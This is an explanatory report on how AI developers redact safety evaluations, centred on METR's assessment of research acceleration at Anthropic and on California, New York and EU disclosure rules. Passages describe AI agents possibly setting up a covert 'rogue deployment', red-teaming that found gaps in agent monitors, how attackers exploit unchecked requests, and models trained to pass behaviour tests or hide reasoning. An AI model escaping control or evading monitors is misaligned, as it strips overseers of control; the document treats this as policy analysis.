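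The unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. He reports that adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the date when most Anthropic employees gained access to it. The unreleased models' scores were confidential and useful to reviewers, and Anthropic allowed METR to include them in the published trend.

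METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 2, and the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have reached only 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

Employees gave a much more dramatic estimate in informal polls on the messaging service Slack, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. An engineer who writes an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

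METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can examine the benchmark trend, but METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR wrote that it could still freely share its highest-level conclusions. The assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items are key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in training methods that get more out of the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

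It is fairly easy to see why both reviewers and competitors would want these items:

| Withheld evidence | Possible use to a reviewer | Possible use to a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate measures | Checking whether the acceleration also appears outside the benchmarks | Seeing which parts of Anthropic's research are going best |
| Algorithmic progress | Separating better methods from more computing power | Measuring how far behind its own methods are |
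| Bottlenecks | Judging whether the acceleration will continue | Learning which problems to solve first |
| Forecasts | Preparing for more capable models | Deciding when to invest or release a model |

METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove, but it wrote that its table and in-text notes cover every redaction important to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what kinds of evidence are missing.

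Anthropic said it redacted confidential details to avoid speeding up its competitors. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, defended the redactions in a post on X. According to Brinsa, McCandlish said he shared many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

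METR had called Anthropic's redactions reasonable when it reviewed the company's pilot report. In November, it recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and said the public had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The loss matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Two careful reviewers could therefore look at the same file and disagree. Outsiders now have only one team's reading and no way to form their own.

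Someone who had only the published numbers, including the 1.4, could reasonably estimate an acceleration well below two. Mowshowitz infers that METR published the part of its case it was allowed to publish, and that the private part is stronger. He may be right, but the public report would look much the same if METR had read too much into ambiguous private data.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. A right to disclose redactions is little help when the evaluator never sees the evidence, though METR could at least tell readers that the check was cancelled. Without the data, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the result would have been embarrassing.

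### The four-company report

METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers, published in May 2026, required less trust from readers, because the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where METR said so. METR concluded that the companies' internal AI agents plausibly had the means and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without any person knowing. Six months later, Anthropic had withheld most of METR's best evidence about research speed.

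The difference probably has a lot to do with the questions METR was studying. METR could investigate whether agents could escape their developer's control by testing the models itself and describing how they behaved. Such results can expose a model's weaknesses but reveal little about how the company built it. But to find out how fast Anthropic's research was moving, METR needed the company's own measurements and plans, which are much closer to what a competitor wants.

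METR also published its review of Anthropic's August risk report on 5 November, under the same redaction rights. It described the redactions that mattered but did not warn that most of its best evidence was missing. That fits the idea that the question matters more than the developer's general attitude to openness. Anthropic may also have become more protective of research data as competition increased, and two reports are too few to rule that out.

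### A request from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Byrne asked for the unredacted assessment by 4 December, or else an explanation of each redaction.

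In a letter sent on the day of the deadline, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that the redacted information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

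Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same heading, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for keeping commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that had to judge the risks to the country.

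White's letter does not directly answer that point. A competitor gains nothing from a document that only the committee reads, unless someone leaks it. Anthropic could reply that each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that other countries' legislatures would soon ask for copies too. Those concerns are serious, but Anthropic already gives outside evaluators confidential information, so it would have to explain why a committee could not meet similar conditions.

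Members of Parliament would probably need expert help to judge whether METR's estimate was right. They could more easily check whether the redactions matched Anthropic's explanation, which would fit a passage about a new training method but not one that was merely embarrassing.

Anthropic's explanation is also much less detailed than EMA would expect. White identified a harm, which is better than calling the material a trade secret, but did not connect it to particular passages. Byrne originally asked for an explanation of each redaction, which is close to what drug companies already have to provide.

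Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety". The company sees competition and public safety as connected. White pointed out that Amodei had called on the industry in September to "pace the frontier", and had just proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. A company that wants AI to advance more slowly has a coherent reason not to publish details that would help its competitors speed up. But legislators need good evidence of how fast AI is advancing now to set a speed limit, so Anthropic's proposal also strengthens the committee's case for seeing the data.

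Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them to get the report at all. He also endorsed the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would replace a request with a legal order.

### Publishing verdicts or evidence

An evaluator could avoid many of these arguments over redaction by publishing only its verdict, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this would be a mistake. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity in September, before the assessment of Anthropic came out.

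Cotra thinks AI companies' safety claims are too imprecise for evaluators to confirm or refute, although people often talk about "verifying" or "auditing" them. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. If a company reports that a model did well on a test of its behaviour, outsiders may be unable to tell whether training simply taught the model to pass. She concludes that evaluators should do more to produce new evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them.

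Cotra wants readers to be able to judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves, though they would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying. She gives METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a good though imperfect example. METR explained its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment can't do the same, because they lack most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

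One benefit Cotra expects is that companies would learn from each other's safety work. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so their researchers read one another's published papers and risk reports. These are currently often too vague for readers to replicate the work. In this case, Cotra wants publication to help competitors replicate what a company has done, which developers often fear.

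The two aims conflict less if the details concern safety. If Anthropic published a better way to detect misbehaving agents, and OpenAI copied it, the public would probably gain. If Anthropic published a training method that made models more capable, competitors could move faster towards the dangers that worry both Cotra and Anthropic. Some techniques would improve both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could make it both safer and a better product.

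Cotra also expects publication to bring in scientists who don't work for AI companies. They would share the harm from a catastrophe but gain much less than employees from faster progress, so they might balance safety and speed differently. And publication would let others judge the evaluators. If an evaluator releases only a verdict, a careful investigation and a superficial one can look the same, and a developer could hire whichever evaluator was friendliest.

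Mowshowitz quotes a later comment by Cotra, who thought, from her reading of METR's November assessment and Anthropic's safety framework, that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A scientist who wanted to argue that the acceleration was 1.4-fold, and that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold, would need to examine the evidence that led METR to favour a twofold estimate.

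The developers' argument is strongest for details that tell a competitor what to do next, such as how Anthropic overcame a bottleneck. It is weaker for summary figures, because competitors already know from the public report that research at Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before, and a more precise estimate of the overall speedup would add little. Figures for separate stages of training are harder to classify, because they could show a competitor where to invest. Outsiders can't tell how many redactions fall into each group.

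### Doubts about METR's independence

The more an evaluator has to leave out of its published report, the more its independence matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't revoke.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who did not have the conflict reviewed that person's work.

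METR depends on Anthropic for access, though not for fees. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies give it access again. METR's right to say that a finding depends on hidden evidence protects readers only if METR is willing to use it when a company would prefer silence. As with the trusted reader who clears a file in the earlier example, METR's reassurance is less valuable the more often it would give the same reassurance about a bad file.

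The November assessment is a poor test of that willingness, even though its finding of rapid acceleration sounds alarming. Anthropic's leaders had already been saying much the same thing, and White and McCandlish both broadly agreed with METR. Appearing to progress quickly may even help a company that is seeking investors. METR's critical October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment is better evidence of its independence.

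Gyges's point about staffing is easier to quantify. The November assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks. If METR did the same work at four developers at once, and the developers barred evaluators from working at more than one, it would need ten people for that work alone. METR has also worked with Amazon and advises several government bodies.

An evaluator with no social ties to Anthropic would still lack authority over the company if it worked on the same terms as METR. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but Gyges rejects the comparison because METR does not have a bank supervisor's power over Anthropic. METR could not make the company continue with the check on computing power, and it could not overrule a redaction.

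## What do AI laws let developers withhold?

In California, and from January 2027 in New York, large AI developers must publish safety documents but may black out trade secrets and several other kinds of information. State officials don't routinely receive the full text. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice give a regulator the full documents but publish only summaries, and in some cases no summary at all. None of these rules sets up a procedure for reviewing each redaction, as EMA does for drug companies.

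### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

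A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe "the character and justification" of the redaction in the published version, as far as it can without revealing what it wants to protect. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The law doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be. It could be as short as Anthropic's footnotes in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR had the full text, so it noticed that one of the footnotes gave the wrong reason. A state official with only the public version would have had no grounds to doubt it.

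California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company in that group, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. An unnecessary redaction would arguably make a document non-compliant, but the attorney general would first need some reason to suspect one. A tip could come from an employee, because a developer may not stop employees who work on these risks from telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe happened. The five-year rule would help the attorney general check the tip, because the original text should still exist.

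The redaction clause covers only material that a developer put in the document. The law requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer can leave out an awkward result without showing that anything is missing. The main safeguard is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. A summary that omits the one alarming test might break that rule. Anthropic's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" would be a harder case, because it was arguably accurate and concerned the speed of research. Even if a court treated it as a statement about compliance with the framework, the law would exempt it if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

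Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use internally. They send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Only staff with a specific need may see the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law. An earlier version of the bill would have made internal-use assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis of the final changes. Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another version, described in the California Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, would have required annual outside audits of developers' compliance from 2030, but the final law does not require audits.

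### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a bill rewriting it on 27 March 2026. The rewrite brought the act into line with California's law, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The redaction clause in the new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, matches California's almost word for word, with the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to explain and the same five-year retention period.

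The rewrite made the redaction rules stricter in one respect and looser in two. The original act also let developers redact confidential information in general and details that would affect the privacy of employees or customers, according to JD Supra. New York has dropped those grounds. But the original was stricter in requiring developers to keep their safety protocols for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division ask for the unredacted protocol, a power the new text doesn't include.

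New York could partly restore that access without passing another law. The rewrite creates an office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules, which DWT contrasts with the limited powers of California's agency. The office may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, though the act doesn't specify whether the copies would have to be unredacted. It could probably also require fuller explanations, but abolishing the trade secret ground would contradict the act.

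The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, developers send confidential summaries of internal risks every three months, but in New York the office must agree to any other schedule. The final act leaves out the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that were in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

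### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, or they can show compliance in another way. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

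Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer gives its unredacted safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer also sends the office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report first. It may redact the model report only where national security law requires redaction.

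The model report has to contain a lot that a competitor would like to see. The developer describes the techniques it plans to use over the next six months and gives the results of every test relevant to the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each test. Random selection makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The developer should also tell the AI Office about changes that could affect risk more widely, such as a new design that makes training much more efficient. Anthropic redacted comparable information about its training methods in the pilot risk report it published in 2025.

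The public gets much less, because developers have to publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove material if publishing it would weaken their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", which looks broader than trade secrets. The code doesn't require them to mark or explain the removals. They don't have to publish a summary of a model report if the model counts as at least as safe as one that has already been through the process.

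Developers must keep detailed documentation of the model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. The AI Office can ask for it during that time.

*Article 78* of the European Union's AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need to assess the risk and use their powers, must store the data securely, and must delete them once they are no longer needed. These rules make it safer for a developer to hand over the full text. But the regulator may have deleted its copy by the time a later reviewer wants to know what the AI Office saw, so the reviewer may need the developer's own ten-year archive.

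The code also limits developers' control over some outside evaluators. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models on the market, unless a model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. Developers' disclosure procedures may delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for at most 30 business days, about six weeks, except in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. These rules protect evaluators who find a flaw by testing a model. They would have helped METR less in November 2026, because its most informative evidence came from Anthropic's internal records.

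All developers of general-purpose models in the EU, not only the most advanced ones, must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the AI Office supplies a template for this summary. A standard template makes it harder to leave out a whole topic, as the US registry of drug trials showed. The summary is more useful to a publisher checking whether a developer used its articles than to someone judging whether the model is dangerous.

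### The rules side by side

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | Summaries of both, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Grounds for withholding | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, sensitive commercial information |
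| Must the developer explain? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No |
| Who receives the full text? | Nobody automatically | Nobody automatically, though the new office may ask for frameworks | The AI Office |
| How long must the developer keep it? | Five years | Five years | At least ten years after the model goes on the market, for detailed documentation |
| Who can overrule a redaction? | No set procedure, but the attorney general can sue | The same | No set procedure for the public summaries |

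### Hattingh's criticism

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (2025), published two weeks before California's bill became law, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, criticised that bill and similar ones in New York, Michigan and Illinois. He accepted that developers need to protect trade secrets, but objected that the bills protected these secrets even when the public needed the information to understand a catastrophic risk.

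AI developers could claim many things as trade secrets, and Hattingh's examples include training data, computing power, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and even the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability. He imagines a developer that invents a very efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole test, and readers could not judge whether it was any good.

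He proposed barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks and how the developer manages them. Developers could still withhold it for another reason, such as public safety. A law could also name some items that always stay secret, such as model weights.

Hattingh also wanted a way to contest redactions. The developer would send the attorney general each redaction and the reasons for it. If the attorney general disagreed, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to convey the information, and would then publish a corrected document. This is close to EMA's procedure. Hattingh points out that US rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge companies' secrecy claims, and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

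Neither California nor New York adopted either proposal. Both laws allow only "necessary" redactions, so the attorney general can argue in court that a redaction was unnecessary. But a redaction can be necessary to protect a trade secret and still hide a fact that readers need.

Most of the redactions EMA rejected in its first year failed because the company's case was weak, not because readers' needs outweighed a real secret. This suggests that the review procedure matters more than the public-interest exception in everyday cases, though Hattingh thought the exception mattered more. If AI developers make similar claims, a reviewer who only checked whether each passage was secret might restore more text than a new legal exception would. The exception would matter most for a few passages that are both secret and important, such as an estimate of effective compute.

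He also wanted the exception early because developers who come to expect that the law will always protect their secrets could later bring a constitutional claim that a stricter disclosure law takes their property, as Monsanto and Philip Morris did. Monsanto's only remedy was compensation, although Hattingh writes that the Supreme Court struck down part of the pesticide law in that case. A stricter AI law might therefore be possible but expensive, though Philip Morris did get a state law struck down.

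The enacted laws also leave this problem open. Developers may have a stronger property claim to the confidential summaries of internal risks than to the redacted documents, because they give the summaries to the state under a law that exempts them from public release. Monsanto's data was in a similar position in the mid-1970s. A legislature that might later want to publish the summaries could weaken that claim by stating now that the exemption is temporary.

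### The case for broad protection

AI developers depend on secrecy more than drug companies do. A drug company that publishes its trial results still has data exclusivity, but an AI developer that publishes a training method usually has no comparable protection, so competitors can use it immediately. The state can order a developer to restore a wrongly redacted passage, but nobody can make published information secret again. The restored passage may be of little use, though, if the developer has already replaced the model.

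Letting developers redact on broad grounds may also make their documents more informative. California and New York specify the topics a framework must cover but let developers decide how much to write about most of them. If developers had to publish every sensitive sentence they wrote, some would write fewer, and readers would lose the black boxes that show where something is missing. Drug companies have similarly been advised to keep confidential details out of their trial reports.

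Anthropic argued in 2025 for light and flexible transparency rules, partly because methods for testing models go out of date within months. A fixed list of facts that developers must publish could also go out of date, because a detail that is harmless today might help someone misuse a more capable model next year.

Officials would also need the skill to decide disputes. The EU safety chapter's drafters thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people and warned that it would struggle to hire experts under its usual rules. A smaller state office that ruled on redactions could release a dangerous detail by mistake. California's legislature similarly justified keeping the internal-risk summaries confidential by saying that their release could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

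These are good reasons to be careful about publication, but they don't justify denying a regulator confidential access to the unredacted text. The EU's code already provides for such access, and Anthropic has shown unredacted reports to METR. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and a competitor or foreign government might well target an office that held several developers' secrets. Regulators could limit that risk by reading the documents on the developer's premises. The case for letting the developer alone decide what is a trade secret is therefore much weaker than the case for protecting trade secrets.

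### Enforcement and redactions so far

There has been little time to test these rules. New York cannot enforce its rewritten act until January 2027. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, including the power to request information and to recall a model, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on safety incidents, in anonymized and aggregated form. It doesn't have to count redactions, though EMA did in its first-year report. New York's reports start a year later and don't have to count redactions either.

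Anthropic's 2026 risk reports contain redactions made since California's law took effect, but the law may not cover all of those redactions. It requires a developer to explain redactions in documents published to comply with it. A long risk report goes well beyond the summaries the law requires, and Anthropic published its first redacted report before the law took effect. A developer that publishes such a report voluntarily may be free to redact it without explanation, but its statements about catastrophic risk still must not be misleading.

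The state laws could also lose force before anyone tests them. DWT notes that President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets.

### Federal bills

As of early December 2026, none of the three proposals before Congress had become law. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, risk-management frameworks and model cards, with duties that depend on the developer's size. An auditor would presumably need access to confidential evidence, which neither state law guarantees to any outsider.

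Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards to replace differing state rules. But Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the revised FRONTIER Act and the two other proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator that can refuse approval can insist on seeing evidence first, as medicines agencies do. A duty to publish some of that evidence would also be easier to defend against a property claim, because the developer would receive approval in return. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could inspect internal records directly, so they would rely less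 on what the developer chose to write down. What the public learned would still depend on what the rules let those evaluators publish.

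## Where could the line be drawn for AI systems?

EMA has published a list of items that it usually refuses to let companies hide in a clinical report, but no such list exists for AI. The closest thing is a documentation form attached to the EU's code of practice, which sorts facts about a model by who should receive them. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the recipients can be the AI Office, national authorities and companies that build products on the model. The final form kept all three, according to a summary by the law firm AKD, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Neither version has a column for the public, though the drafters encouraged developers to consider publishing some of their answers.

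To add that column, someone would have to decide, for each item, whether a reviewer needs it and whether it would help a competitor or an attacker, such as someone who wants to misuse or steal the model. Sometimes a less detailed version, such as a range, a ratio or a sample, would serve the reviewer almost as well.

| Item | Does a reviewer need it? | Does it help a competitor? | Does it help an attacker? | Coarser form that might serve |
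|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rarely, if the reviewer can test the model | Yes, enormously | Yes, enormously | Supervised access to the model |
| Training methods | Sometimes, for example if training could teach a model to hide its reasoning | Yes | Sometimes | Answers to specific questions about what the developer did |
| Compute totals | Yes, to check claims about how far a model has advanced | Yes | Little | A rounded ratio to the previous model |
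| Training data | Partly, especially for dangerous subjects | Yes | Sometimes | The subjects included and excluded |
| Test scores | Yes | Little | Little, unless they point to a vulnerable model | None needed in most cases |
| Test questions | Yes, to judge what a score means | A little, since a model can train on them | Yes, if they concern weapons | A random sample with dangerous details removed |
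| Transcripts | Yes, to check how the developer interpreted the model's behaviour | Sometimes | Sometimes | Short extracts, some of them random |
| Incident records | Yes | A little | Yes, until the developer fixes the flaw | Counts by type now and a full account later |
| Safeguard coverage | Yes | A little | Yes, if they learn where the gaps are | The percentage covered, without the location of the gaps |
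| Measures of research speed | Yes | Yes, especially the detailed ones | Little | A range that shows how close the estimate is to any threshold |

These answers describe typical cases, and a test's result can change them. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, sorts the contents of biological safety tests into public, trusted and private tiers. The name of the model tested would normally be public, but not if the test revealed a serious weakness that someone could exploit. The paper also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because the details of a failed attempt are less useful to an attacker.

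Publishing the details only when a model fails to help with a weapon makes sense for each test on its own, but readers can then take a missing section as a sign that the model succeeded. A developer could avoid this by deciding how much detail to publish before it runs the test.

### Ranges, ratios and samples

A disclosed range can be too wide to help. Suppose a developer discloses only that each of its last two models used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ computing operations. The newer model could have used the same amount as the older one or nearly ten times as much, so a reviewer can't tell whether to expect a big jump in ability.

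A ratio is a better answer to that question. But if a competitor already knows that the older model used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, "four times as much" reveals that the newer one used 8 × 10²⁵. Each later ratio would reveal another total. "Three to five times as much" leaves the competitor with a range of 6 × 10²⁵ to 10 × 10²⁵ and still shows the reviewer that the increase is large.

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, explains why a reviewer might want the exact compute total. Compute, dataset size, training length and the model's expected ability should roughly fit together, and if they don't, someone should ask why. A company may object that competitors could use the same figures to estimate its costs and release dates. The EU's draft form handles a similar problem by having developers record a model's parameter count both to two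 significant figures and as one of eight ranges. A regulator could receive the figure while another reader receives the range.

Comparisons in words can be even vaguer. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August risk report described its unreleased Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". This helps readers who know Mythos 5 well, but they still have to guess how much more capable Model 2 is.

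Publishing a sample works well for test questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard, developed with 23 experts, for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Under this standard, developers would publish an example question with the model's answer. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends publishing one example question, with details such as the name of a virus removed.

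Publishing one question from a test lets readers see what kind of test it was, but not judge its quality well. If 10% of the questions are flawed, one chosen at random has a 10% chance of being flawed, and five have about a 41% chance of including at least one flawed question. If the developer chooses the questions, even five may reveal no flaws. An outside reader could pick the questions by number instead, then check that any edits removed only dangerous details.

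Much of what McCaslin and colleagues want reported is safe to publish. Their checklist includes the number of questions, how the developer graded the answers, the exact version of the model, how well people did on the same test, and which safeguards were active. Safeguards can change what a score means. A model that refuses every dangerous question may score close to zero, but it would score much higher if someone got around its refusals.

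### Safeguard coverage

Safeguard coverage is the share of a model's use that its filters or monitors check. Suppose a monitor checks 80% of all requests and catches 95% of the harmful ones it checks. If harmful requests are spread evenly across all requests, it catches 76% of them. But if attackers learn which requests go unchecked, they can send only requests of that kind, and the monitor catches none of them.

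A reviewer therefore needs both percentages, while an attacker mainly needs to know where the gap is. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* shows how much a developer can reveal about a past gap. Readers learn from the headline alone how large the gap was, who was using the model and which protection was missing, but none of this would help someone defeat a filter that is switched on.

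Weaknesses in a working monitor are harder to publish. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, also found several. If developers build their monitors in similar ways, a detailed account of one company's weakness could help an attacker at another, even after the first company has fixed it.

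The Frontier Model Forum would share such details more widely once the developer has fixed the flaw, or after a set period such as 12 months. Until then, the developer could publish how many serious gaps the testers found, how long they searched and how many gaps remain open. If one tester found six gaps in three weeks and five are now closed, readers can tell that the monitoring was fairly easy to beat and has improved. Anthropic could have included a summary like this in its August report in place of the examples of weak monitoring it withheld.

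The summary would still be open to abuse, since the developer decides what counts as a serious gap. An outside tester should make that decision, or at least be free to publish its disagreement.

### Research speed

A competitor may gain a lot from knowing how fast a company's research is moving, though an attacker gains little. The company therefore has reason to publish a coarse figure. Instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", Anthropic could have published a range such as 1.7 to 2.3, which would have hidden its exact estimate but shown readers that it might have reached the threshold.

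Readers also need to know which tasks have become faster. Suppose AI makes coding eight times as fast, and researchers used to spend half their time on it. Work that took 10 hours now takes 5 hours of other tasks and about 0.6 hours of coding, so the researchers are about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even instant coding could only double their speed. If coding used to take up 80% of their time, the same eightfold improvement would make them 3.3 times as fast.

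Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's published figures on code output to estimate how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Anthropic could narrow such disagreements by publishing roughly how its researchers divide their time, which would probably be of little use to a competitor.

Anthropic could also have published the 16 anonymous answers behind the employee survey in its February report. Readers could then have seen that one answer, which Anthropic counted as a "no", was missing.

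The detailed measures that Anthropic removed from METR's November assessment are harder to summarise safely. An evaluator could publish which way each withheld measure pointed without revealing what it measured. If five of seven pointed to a more than twofold speed-up, readers would learn more than they do from an overall verdict. The evaluator would also have to explain how much the five overlapped, because readers couldn't otherwise tell whether they were independent or largely repeated the same data.

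### Limits of the comparison with medicines

Data exclusivity has no counterpart in AI, so EMA's rules would cost an AI developer more than they cost a drug company.

The lack of a regulator is a reason to allow less redaction in AI. When EMA allows a redaction, its own staff have already read the passage. In AI, usually no regulator holds the full file, so the public version may be the only evidence that anyone outside the company can check. A redaction of the same length can therefore do more damage than in a drug dossier.

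Private institutions might fill some of that gap. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurers, auditors and large customers can push developers to reduce risk, and that standardised disclosures would help them do it. An insurer could refuse to cover a developer that won't show it the evidence. But insurers would struggle to assess models that even the developers don't fully understand, and they mainly care about losses they might have to pay for.

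AI tests are also less standardised than drug trials. A specialist who reads that a company ran a bioequivalence study knows roughly what the study involved, but the name of an AI test is less informative. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. The change may have improved the test, but outsiders can interpret the new scores only if the developer documents what it changed. An AI developer would therefore have to publish more about its methods than a drug company does to give reviewers the same confidence.

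*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, compares the amount of testing in the two industries. A common statistical rule says that if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 groups could get dangerous help from a model, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. At $1 million per attempt, the physician's figure for a well-funded group, that would cost $3 billion.

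Developers typically rely on teams of three to ten experts, according to the same essay. Even if ten separate teams all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in four, so such a test would not be strong evidence even if it were published in full.

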